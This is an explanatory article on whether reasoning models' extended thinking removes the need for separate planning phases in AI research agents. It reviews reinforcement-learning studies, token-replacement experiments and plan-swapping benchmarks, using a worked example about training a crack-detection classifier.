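# Whether extended reasoning replaces explicit planning in AI research agents

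## Reasoning models, scaffolds and the difference between choosing an approach and carrying it out

An AI research agent is a language model attached to a program that lets it read files, write code, run experiments and see the results. Its tasks include improving a classifier, speeding up a training run and reproducing a published result. An agent's results depend on which approach it chooses and how well it carries it out. Builders of earlier agents often handled part of that choice separately from the model's turn-by-turn work, by having the model write a plan before writing code or by using a search program to pick which attempt to develop next. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, popularized reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer or act. A model that already weighs alternatives while it reasons might not need a separate planning step. But the reasoning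 might go mostly into debugging, tuning and checking whatever approach the model started with, in which case a separate plan or search program would still help.

### What makes a model a reasoning model

The word "reasoning" here describes an output format and does not imply that the model thinks as people do. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, uses it for a model that works through a question step by step in an intermediate trace before giving its final answer. The format began as a prompting technique. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the "think step by step" prompt to a May 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, and calls o1 a specialized extension of that technique.

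Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set during training, but o1-style training does. OpenAI kept its method private, but DeepSeek published the one it used for R1. The model receives a mathematics or programming problem and writes a trace and an answer. A program checks the answer, using a symbolic calculator or a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded kind of output more likely. As Raschka points out, DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and some formatting, not the content of the trace, and the model still learned to backtrack and correct itself.

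OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that the model similarly learned to split hard steps into easier ones and to "try a different approach when the current one isn't working". On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of problems with one sample per problem, against 12% for its non-reasoning predecessor GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

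Being able to "try a different approach" does not solve the whole problem of choosing research directions. Unlike in a mathematics exam, where a change of approach takes only some more text and the problem has a known answer, a change in research can take hours of computing, and the result may be too noisy to show whether the change was a good one.

Longer reasoning is one way to use more inference-time compute, the computation done when a trained model is used. More attempts and more tool calls also use more of it, and can produce similar gains. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. GPT-4o reached medal standard in 17.0% of them with six attempts at each, while the early reasoning model o1-preview did so in 16.9% with one attempt at each.

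Developers control how much a model thinks through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's developer guide lists values from none through low, medium and high to max, though not every model accepts all of them. Within each level, the model still uses fewer tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) on easy tasks. OpenAI recommends low effort for "execution-oriented coding" and high effort for "deep planning", but cites no experiment to support this.

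The effort setting works because the model was trained to respond to it. Raschka describes how the developers of Inkling, an open-weight model, did this during reinforcement learning. They stated an effort level in the prompt and penalized the model for each token it wrote, heavily at low effort and lightly at high effort, so it learned to write more at higher effort levels. Forcing a model to keep writing is cruder and helps much less. *AlphaOne* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that appends the word "wait" when a model is about to stop reasoning. Across six benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by between 0.15 and 1.48 percentage points on three open models, all small by present standards. The paper's own method, which inserts many such words early and then cuts the deliberation off, gained between 4.65 and 6.15 points and used fewer tokens on average than the "wait"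 method.

### Scaffolds and planning phases

The running example is an invented task. A factory photographs metal parts, and one part in fifty has a crack. An existing script trains a small image classifier to find the cracked ones. The agent has eight hours and one graphics processor to raise the classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of cracked parts it flags and the share of sound parts it passes. A classifier that calls every part sound is right about 98% of the photographs but has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. The script's loss function, the quantity that training is meant to minimize, counts every photograph equally, so missing the cracked parts raises the loss only slightly.

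The model cannot run the script without a scaffold, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the system that enables a model to act as an agent by processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning results. Some papers say "harness" instead, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how much confusion the two words cause. For the cracked parts, the scaffold would supply a terminal, a file editor, the task description, a memory of earlier runs and a loop that feeds each result back to the model until the eight hours are up. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes scaffolds ranging from those that delegate nearly every decision to the model to those that keep it "on a tight leash" of programmed branches.

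In an explicit planning phase, the scaffold prompts the model to read the task and the script and write a plan before it can edit anything. The plan might be to count the photographs in each class, check how many cracks the current classifier misses, try a loss that gives cracks more weight, and only then tune the learning rate (the size of each training step). The scaffold then adds the plan to the prompt, and the model starts work. Current coding agents still offer this kind of planning. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its Codex agent covers a plan mode, and OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* provides a template for a design document that the agent follows from design to implementation.

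With implicit planning, there is no such document. The agent runs the script, sees that the classifier catches few cracks, reasons about the cause and picks its next action, and repeats this after every result. Anthropic describes this pattern in its documentation on adaptive thinking, which lets Claude think between tool calls and determine on each request whether to think at all. An implicit plan exists only in the reasoning tokens, so a scaffold that discards them discards the plan. When developers used a newer programming interface to pass GPT-5's earlier reasoning back to it, its score on a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks rose from 73.9% to 78.2%. OpenAI attributes the gain partly to the model no longer having to rebuild its plan after each tool call.

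### Choosing and executing

Suppose an agent decides that the learning rate is the problem in the cracked-parts task. It tries twenty values, recovers from a crash and submits the best run. It does every step competently, but the score barely moves because the problem was the loss function. Another agent changes the loss function clumsily and wastes two hours on a bug, but still scores much higher. The agents differ in approach choice, which is the decision about which hypothesis, method or part of the system to work on. Execution is everything after that decision: implementing, debugging, running and measuring.

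The average result of many runs combines both:

Expected score = Σ P(a) × S(a), summed over all approaches a

P(a) is the chance that the agent chooses approach a, and S(a) is its average score when it carries out a, including failed runs. The chances add up to 1, so if an agent tries several approaches in one run, the experimenter needs a rule for which one counts, such as the one behind the final submission. The split between P and S also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the list of approaches. For example, picking a good range of learning rates counts toward S if "learning rate" is a single approach, but toward P if each range is listed separately. The experimenter therefore has to fix the list before looking at results.

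For the cracked parts, the agent can either tune the learning rate, which gives an average balanced accuracy of 0.64, or reweight the loss, which gives 0.80. It tunes the learning rate in 70% of runs and reweights the loss in 30%, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.688.

If the agent chooses better but executes as before, picking the loss half the time, its expected score becomes 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.720. If it instead chooses as before but executes better, so that the learning-rate runs reach 0.66 and the loss runs 0.86, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.86, which is also 0.720. Anyone who sees only the final scores cannot tell the two agents apart. An agent that improves in both ways reaches 0.760. This is slightly more than the two separate gains would add up to, because better execution raises the score by 0.06 on the loss runs and only 0.02 on the learning-rate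 runs.

### The two-by-two test

The dispute over planning can be put as a prediction about an experiment with four conditions: low or high reasoning effort, each with and without an explicit planning phase. If the planning phase affects only the choice, its benefit in the two-approach example is

planning gain = (rise in the chance of choosing the loss) × (S of the loss − S of the learning rate)

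Under substitution, the model at high effort finds the better approach by itself, so a plan raises P by less and the planning gain shrinks. On the execution-only view, extra reasoning raises S but leaves P unchanged, so a plan improves the choice as much at high effort as at low. A third possibility is that reasoning improves the choice and a written plan improves it further, by about the same amount as before. The table illustrates each claim with invented numbers, starting from the same agent at low effort. For that agent, the plan raises the chance of choosing the loss from 0.3 to 0.6 and the score from 0.688 to 0.736, a gain of 0.048.

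| Claim | Chance of choosing the loss at high effort, without / with plan | Score at high effort, without / with plan | Planning gain at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.736 / 0.744 | 0.008 |
| Execution only | 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.720 / 0.780 | 0.060 |
| The two add up | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.720 / 0.768 | 0.048 |

With these numbers, final scores distinguish substitution from the other two claims, but they barely distinguish execution-only from adding up. Those two claims give the unplanned agent the same score, 0.720, and their planning gains differ by about 0.01. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to record which approach each run took.

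Scores alone can also make it look as if reasoning has replaced planning when it hasn't. Suppose high effort leaves the agent's choice of approach unchanged but improves its tuning enough that the learning-rate runs reach 0.74, while the loss runs reach 0.82. The planning gain falls by half, from 0.048 to 0.024, only because a wrong choice now lowers the score by less. A written plan may also help execution by keeping the steps in order, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

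Developers' advice gives some support to both views. For GPT-4.1, a model without built-in reasoning, OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* reports that prompting for explicit planning raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, by 4%. The prompt required planning before every tool call and reflection after it, so the improvement could have come from better choices or from fewer editing mistakes. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 comes close to stating the substitution claim outright, explaining that prompted planning matters more at minimal effort because the model has fewer reasoning tokens for internal planning. For GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI told developers to remove prompts for an upfront plan, but its stated reason was that such prompts can make the model stop too early, not that the plan is redundant. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* supports the execution view, recommending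 higher effort because it can help the model persist through the final checks on long tasks. None of this guidance reports a four-condition experiment.

### Why two different models cannot settle it

Comparing a reasoning model's score with an ordinary model's on the same task doesn't alone show whether the reasoning model chose better approaches or carried them out better. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts and GPT-4o in 8.7%, both inside AIDE, a scaffold that runs its own search over solutions. But o1-preview also handed in a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts, against 54.9% for GPT-4o. If it had won medals at GPT-4o's rate per valid submission, it would have won them in about 13.1% of attempts. By this rough arithmetic, more than half of its lead could come from producing a file that the grader accepts, which is mostly execution. The rest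 may come from better choices of approach or from better execution. The two models also went through different training, and o1-preview may have known more about Kaggle competitions. The comparison also has to use the same scaffold for both models, because GPT-4o's medal rate ranged from 0.8% to 8.7% across three scaffolds.

Varying the effort setting on a single model is cleaner because the weights stay the same, but it changes more than the amount of thinking. Anthropic says its effort parameter affects all the tokens Claude produces, including tool calls, and OpenAI's setting for GPT-5 also controls how readily the model calls tools. A high-effort agent may therefore run more experiments on the cracked parts and learn from the results that the loss is at fault, even if its initial judgment was no better. A careful study caps the number of experiments the agent can run, or at least reports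 how many it ran.

Effort labels don't mean the same thing across models either. Evaluation software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, converts "high" into a budget of 16,000 thinking tokens for Claude models from 3.7 to 4.5, but passes the label itself to later Claude models, which set the amount themselves. The minimum amount of reasoning is also rising. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol don't allow reasoning to be turned off, so the low-effort half of the experiment already includes some internal planning. If a written plan adds little at low effort, the model may have no use for plans, or its low-effort reasoning may already replace them.

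## What training on long reasoning changes inside the model

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct final answers, so its higher scores don't show whether its choices improved, its execution improved, or both. Researchers have studied this question through theory, the text that models write at different stages of training, and comparisons with the base model (the model before this training). Nearly all of the experiments use open models and mathematics problems.

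### When reinforcement learning favors thinking

A thought changes nothing outside the model and earns no reward, so it isn't obvious why a method that reinforces only rewarded behavior should produce thinking. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) answer this by extending the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule p for how actions change the state, a reward r and a discount factor γ, which is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent takes to reach it. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

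A thought MDP adds to an ordinary MDP a set of thought states T, a set of thought actions C and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. At each step, the policy uses the environment state s and the thought state τ to choose either an ordinary action or a thought action. Ordinary actions can change only s and can earn a reward, while thought actions change only τ and earn no reward. For a language model, the thought state is the text written so far that the grader ignores, and a thought action adds to that text.

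Each thought state therefore switches on its own sub-policy, a way of acting that the model already contains. Reinforcement learning repeatedly replaces the current action with whichever one leads to more reward under the current policy. Hanna and Corrado prove that this step selects a thought leading from τ to τ′ only if

γ × v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

where v is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it carries on with its current policy. Take the cracked-parts task with γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent tunes the learning rate by default, for a score of 0.64. If a thought about the rarity of cracks makes it reweight the loss instead, for 0.80, the thought is worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 and training can favor it. If the model has no working routine for reweighting a loss, the same thought leads back to 0.64, is worth only 0.576, and training favors acting at once.

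On this account, training teaches a model to choose among things it can already do. The theory also implies that an optimal policy never thinks, because taking the best action immediately avoids the discount on delayed rewards. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions, where the starting policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches its thought state and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks there without thinking. A language model that keeps encountering new problems presumably never reaches this optimal policy.

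Hanna and Corrado also trained a small model on a five-by-five grid. In pre-training, it learned to walk to the lower right corner after writing "A" and to the upper left after writing "B". They then rewarded it only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. The model learned to write "A", walk, write "B" and walk again, much faster than a copy that could not write the letters, while models without the pre-training learned nothing. Writing thoughts can thus let a model combine old skills in a new order. Their evidence from language models is weaker. Putting the correct partial sums in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at adding five four-digit numbers from about 5% to 96%, but it left only the last addition to do.

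### Planning tokens and execution tokens

If training mainly teaches choice, its effects should appear in the words that steer a solution. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, identified these words automatically. They collected correct solutions, extracted every phrase of three to five words, grouped phrases with similar meanings and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. These groups contain recurring strategic phrases, such as "let's try a different approach". The paper counts tokens inside these phrases as planning tokens and all other tokens, from arithmetic to formatting, as execution tokens.

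Across eight language and vision-language models, the two kinds of token generally changed in sequence. Early in training, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens, and then their certainty leveled off. The variety of strategic phrases kept growing, along with accuracy and answer length. In stronger starting models, the early phase was short or missing. Wang and colleagues conclude that execution improves first and that strategy then accounts for most of the gains. They also had GPT-4o sort the models' failures by cause, and planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors. For Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors didn't fall at all, which fits poorly with an early phase of better execution. Wang and colleagues suggest that better execution doesn't lead to a correct answer while the strategy is still wrong.

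One experiment tested whether planning tokens matter more than other tokens by changing how training assigns credit. The usual method, GRPO, samples several answers to a problem and gives every token in an answer the same credit, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average. The experiment's variant, HICRA, adds a fifth of the credit's absolute value to each planning token, so +1 becomes +1.2 and −1 becomes −0.8. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HICRA raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 60.0% to 65.1%, but the score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 72.7% to 72.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, HICRA did worse than GRPO on two of six benchmarks and gained at most 2.1 points on the others.

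These results are stronger evidence that strategic language matters than that the model makes better choices. GRPO's credits cancel out within a group, so HICRA's bonus makes strategic phrases more likely on balance, whether or not they helped. A model that writes "let's try a different approach" more often may be choosing better, or it may just be checking its work more.

### Replacing a few decision tokens

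A more direct test changes the tokens themselves and looks at what happens to the answer. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, let a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, write the solution while a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, computed its own probabilities for every next token. They measured disagreement with the cross-entropy

s = −Σ p_base(y) × log p_reasoning(y), summed over all possible next tokens y

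The score s is high when the base model favors tokens to which the reasoning model gives a low probability. Whenever s passed a fixed threshold and was well above its average over the previous 64 tokens, the reasoning model wrote that one token, and the base model then continued. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Who writes the solution | Share of tokens replaced | Accuracy | At least one of 8 tries correct |
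|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Base model, replaced where the models disagree | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Base model, replaced where the models disagree | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Base model, replaced at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Base model, replaced only at the start | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| 0.6B reasoning model alone | – | 43.4% | 64.1% |
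| 8B reasoning model alone | – | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Replacing about 4% of the tokens closed 91% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model of the same size when each had eight tries, but only 53% of the gap in ordinary accuracy. Replacing six times as many tokens at random helped less, so the choice of positions mattered. The strongest disagreements were mostly in the first fifth of an answer.

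Shen and colleagues classified these tokens with a keyword list. They counted words such as "first", "so", "but", "if" and "wait" as planning, counted numbers and mathematical symbols as execution, and left out all other tokens. Planning words made up 1.9% of the labeled tokens in the base model's own answers and 33.3% of those that the reasoning model supplied, a share 17.6 times as large. The other two thirds of the labeled replacements were execution tokens, so the reasoning model was not only correcting plans.

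The two models in the main comparison also differ in both size and reasoning training. The guiding model has about thirteen times as many parameters as the base model and brings more knowledge to every token. Shen and colleagues repeated the test with two Llama models of equal size, one of them fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. Replacing 3% of the tokens closed only 21% of the eight-try gap, while replacing about 20% closed 91%. When size is equal, the advantage of reasoning training seems to depend on more than a few decisions.

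### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Even if training improves choices, it might only make a model pick more often what it would have picked occasionally anyway. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind that DeepSeek used for R1. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a problem that it solves with probability p per try, the expected value is

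pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of tries and another in 2%, and training raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9% at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard but solvable grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's reasoning traces, did extend what the model could solve. *Base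 Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) also finds that the two kinds of training teach different things, and describes reasoning models as learning heuristics for using mechanisms the base model already has.

Work from 2026 has weakened the claim that RLVR adds nothing, without settling the dispute:

- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with one billion parameters through 13 training checkpoints. Its pass@256 on grade-school mathematics rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, where Yue and colleagues would have expected a fall. Bangera and Gupta still read the result as sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly everything.
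- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems which the base model never solved in 256 tries became solvable during training, while losses on other problems increasingly hid the gain. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 tries, though, so "never solved" doesn't mean out of reach.
- *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving existing skills can itself open up new solutions, because errors multiply along a chain of steps. For example, a 20-step solution succeeds about 1% of the time if each step succeeds 80% of the time, and about 36% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time.

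The last argument makes it harder to separate choosing an approach from executing it. Better execution can turn a hopeless approach into a good one, and training will then reward the model for choosing it.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, come closest to measuring the two separately. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. A program can list every solution and group them by opening, meaning the first number and operation. The model's chance of solving a puzzle through a given opening is the chance that it chooses that opening times the chance that it then completes a solution. These correspond to P(a) and S(a) in the formula for the expected score. They measured completion alone by writing the opening for the model and letting it continue.

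Zhou and Li trained a model with three billion parameters and compared an earlier checkpoint with a later one. Accuracy on a single try rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 tries fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Given an opening, the later checkpoint completed a solution through it 21.2% of the time, up from 11.3%. So the model got better at executing a solution, but the range of openings it chose shrank. The later checkpoint never used 28 of the openings that the earlier one had found, yet it completed solutions through them 52.9% of the time when they were supplied. Prompting it to use a different method barely helped.

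This narrowing can be consistent with the growing variety that Wang and colleagues found, because they counted strategic phrases and Zhou and Li counted first moves. A model can write about its strategy in more ways while starting its solutions in fewer ways. The narrowing also depends on the training recipe. In OLMo-3, a model trained in stages with supervised examples and preference data before RLVR, accuracy rose while the variety of first calculations barely changed.

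An AI research agent has time for only a few approaches, so a model that tries the best one first has improved, even if its range is narrower and it has learned no new approaches. The narrowing does harm when the favored approach is wrong for the task, and someone who supplies a different opening could then help a great deal. In Zhou and Li's experiment, the later checkpoint found more solutions when its tries were spread evenly over the workable openings than when it sampled freely, while the earlier checkpoint gained no significant advantage. More training thus made outside direction more useful in that experiment, whereas it should have become less useful if extended reasoning were replacing planning. However, the direction came from a program that had already solved the puzzle, an advantage no planning phase has.

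### Switching too early and holding on too long

Early reasoning models often judged badly when to change course. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examined QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and science questions and found that they often dropped promising lines of reasoning before working them out, which it calls underthinking. On average across the models tested, wrong answers were 225% longer than correct ones and contained 418% more switches between lines of thought. Hard problems lead to both more searching and more mistakes, so these averages alone don't prove that switching caused the errors.

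The opposite failure also occurred. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) tested three models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME. After every line of thought, they inserted the full correct solution as if the model had just written it, then let the model continue. The reasoning that followed often expressed doubt about the solution, ran for thousands more tokens and sometimes ended on a wrong answer. In one case, the model accepted the right answer nearly 3,000 tokens later, and the reason it gave was the time it had left. Two of the three models were distilled from R1 and the third was very small, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models, even those of 2025.

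Zhou and Li (2026) ran a similar test with a better result. When they inserted a workable opening into failed Countdown attempts, the small model completed a solution through that opening 17.6% of the time. With nothing inserted, a retry from the same point reached some valid solution 11.7% of the time. The model could sometimes use the correction. None of these experiments covers the larger reasoning models that now run research agents, which may switch and persist differently.

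### From mathematics to research

The work on token labels suggests that reasoning training changes how a model steers its solutions, and Zhou and Li's results show that it also improves execution. Applying either finding to research is risky. In Countdown, only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation follow the opening, so the opening almost entirely determines the result. Zhou and Li found that execution became a second bottleneck on longer problems, and research tasks are usually long. The one test by Shen and colleagues outside mathematics used 50 graduate-level science questions, which also have known answers. Replacing about 5% of the tokens raised accuracy from 22.5%, roughly what guessing among four options would give, to 37.1%. The larger reasoning model scored 63.2%.

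The token labels would also miss many research decisions. If an agent working on the cracked parts writes a line of code that gives cracks a weight of 49, it has chosen the approach that matters most. Both labeling schemes would most likely classify that line as execution, since it contains a number and no strategic phrase. They would classify "First, let me check the learning rate" as planning, even though it leads to the weaker approach.

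Reward is the hardest part to transfer. For example, GRPO might train an agent on the cracked-parts task using eight runs. Seven tune the learning rate and score 0.64. The eighth tries a better approach, reweighting the loss, but hits a bug, submits a classifier that calls every part sound, and scores 0.50. The group's average is 0.6225, so every token in the seven ordinary runs gets a credit of +0.0175, and every token in the eighth gets −0.1225. Training then makes reweighting less likely because the agent carried it out badly. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a related problem in mathematics, where training can commit a model to the wrong kind of solution before it has sampled a rare correct one. HICRA would still penalize any planning phrases in the failed run, but would reduce the penalty to −0.098.

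With thousands of runs, some would reweight the loss without the bug, and the credit for that choice would eventually turn positive. But few developers could afford thousands of eight-hour runs, and many research ideas are never clearly confirmed or refuted. Wang and colleagues call for training that gives credit for a correct strategic choice even when the final answer is wrong. Fine-tuning on written plans and reinforcement learning on research ideas are attempts to do this by training the choice directly.

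## Experiments that change only who writes the plan

In a fixed-executor comparison, the same model carries out every plan or idea, and only the source of the plan or idea changes. If a plan from another source raises the score, the model was able to carry out a better approach than the one it would have chosen itself. But this inference holds only if the plan provides no other help, such as facts about the task or steps the planner has already worked out.

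### Borrowed plans for a repair agent

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, made this comparison for software repair. Their executor was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters and no reasoning mode. It worked inside Claude Code, a coding scaffold that Anthropic built for its own models. To swap models without altering the scaffold, the researchers, from Huawei Canada and Queen's University, wrote a program that intercepts Claude Code's requests and translates them for another model.

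The tasks were the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. The executor always had one attempt at each issue and up to 100 turns to make its repair. In the condition with no plan, it received only the issue description. When it planned for itself, it first wrote at most eight steps without changing any code, then received those steps back with an instruction to follow them. In the remaining conditions, a different model wrote the plan.

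| Who wrote the plan | Issues solved | Gain over no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42.8% | – |
| The executor itself | 48.2% | 5.4 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, a larger open model | 49.2% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, used for every planning call | 54.2% | 11.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with Claude Code free to use lighter models for subtasks | 56.0% | 13.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, under either arrangement | 57.8% | 15.0 points |

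The executor solved 75 more issues with Sonnet's plans than it did alone, using the same weights and tools. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that more capable planners write better plans. The two Qwen planners are weak evidence for this, since the larger one has 16 times as many parameters but the executor solved only five more issues with its plans. Most of the gain appeared only when a Claude model wrote the plans.

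### Plan quality or exploration

Thangarajah and colleagues call the improvement "attributable solely to plan quality", because the executor, scaffold, tasks and 100-turn limit stayed the same. But the planning phase had a separate limit of 500 turns, during which the planner could search and read the code. An executor with no plan had to search the code and repair it within 100 turns. They argue that the planner couldn't edit anything, so the extra turns gave it no additional attempts at a repair. But the extra turns did give it more opportunity to find the bug, which is a large part of repairing software.

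In the cracked-parts task, a planner with time to look around might write, "Only one photograph in fifty shows a crack, and the loss ignores this, so reweight it." The instruction to reweight the loss is a choice of approach. The rest reports what the planner found, and an executor that reads it no longer has to investigate. A repair plan that names the faulty file has the same effect. Such plans turn the experiment partly into a hint condition, in which someone tells the agent a key fact or idea. ResearchGym used a condition of this kind, with research ideas as the hints.

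Finding the right file is a common obstacle for models of about this size. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a language model judged where unsuccessful SWE-bench runs first went wrong. More than half of Nemotron-3 30B's unsuccessful runs failed to find the right file, while most of those by two larger models reached the right lines and then wrote a bad patch. If the Qwen executor resembles Nemotron, a plan could let it solve many issues just by pointing to the right file. A stronger planner would probably also search the code better, so the Claude planners' lead doesn't separate the two explanations.

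Even the 5.4 points from self-planning might come from the extra searching. An experimenter could test this by giving the executor 600 turns and no plan, or by giving it a list of the files that the planner found relevant without saying what to do with them. DCAS includes neither control. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that they judged plans only by final scores and that self-planning may partly have improved execution.

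The use of SWE-bench Verified adds another uncertainty. The benchmark has become less trusted as models have had more chances to train on its issues and their solutions, and a planner that has memorized a fix could include it in a plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) raised this contamination problem in *From Plan to Action* and repeated their experiments on SWE-bench Pro, whose designers tried to limit its overlap with training data. Agents followed their instructed plans 13% less closely on average there. DCAS has no results on a second benchmark.

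### Plans without exploration

Self-contained programming problems require no searching because the problem statement contains everything needed to write a plan. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a short numbered plan and another write the program. Plans could not include code, pseudocode or alternative solutions. The researchers turned off thinking in every model that allowed it. For each problem, they gave every coder the same three plans from a given planner. The scores below are the share of 175 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark that each coder solved.

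| Coder | No plan | Its own plan | Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% | 25.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

A better planner can therefore help a lot even when it cannot explore. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark of 217 functions, where GPT-5.6 Sol's plans raised Qwen3-32B's score from 29.5% to 37.9%. Models benefited much less reliably from writing their own plans. On LiveCodeBench, doing so raised the scores of six of fourteen models and lowered those of the other eight. This makes it more plausible that the self-planning gain in DCAS came from searching the code, though an ordered list of steps may also be more useful for repairing a large project than for solving a LiveCodeBench problem.

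These plans also included more than a choice of approach. The prompt asked for data structures, control flow and important operations in the order of execution, which make up most of the solution to a programming puzzle. In the cracked-parts example, an equivalent plan would give the weights as well as the decision to reweight the loss. The experiment shows that a small model can write code from a stronger model's design, but not how much of the benefit came from the choice of approach.

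A plan's value also depended on how good the coder already was. Plans from the older, weaker Qwen3.5-27B raised the share of problems Qwen3-4B solved from 24.6% working alone to 37.7%, but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's share from 58.3% to 50.9%. Qwen3.8-27B still benefited from a stronger planner, solving 71.1% with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why Sonnet's plans did better than Opus's

The 30-billion-parameter executor solved more issues with Sonnet 4.5's plans than with Opus 4.5's, although Opus is the more capable of the two Claude models overall. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest two explanations but don't test them. Opus may write plans that assume more reasoning than the executor can do, while Sonnet may spell out the steps. Alternatively, Claude Code's prompts, which mostly run with models of Sonnet's class, may suit Sonnet's style of planning better.

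Wang and colleagues' results count against the first explanation for an executor of this size. In nine of ten comparisons between groups of models, the same planner was best for every coder. In a comparison of four strong planners, GPT-5.6 Sol's plans were the most useful to every coder with at least 8 billion parameters. Only some smaller coders did better with another planner's plans. Gemma-3-4B, for example, solved 28.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans and 26.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, Opus and Sonnet weren't among the planners, and repair plans may differ more in how much they leave out.

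Opus did better when Claude Code could hand some planning subtasks to lighter models, which slightly supports the second explanation, but the difference was only nine issues. Sonnet led this version of Opus by nine issues and the version that used Opus for every call by 18. For two independent scores on 500 issues, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, or 15 issues. Using the same issues for both planners makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but without repeated runs, the differences could still be mostly chance. Running both sets of plans with a stronger executor, and then in another scaffold, would test the two explanations directly.

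### Plans and reasoning models

Neither DCAS nor the study by Wang and colleagues shows whether extended reasoning replaces planning, because both kept the executor's reasoning off and so cover only the low-reasoning half of the two-by-two test. Even if an executor gains 15 points with its reasoning off, one that reasons for thousands of tokens before acting might gain nothing.

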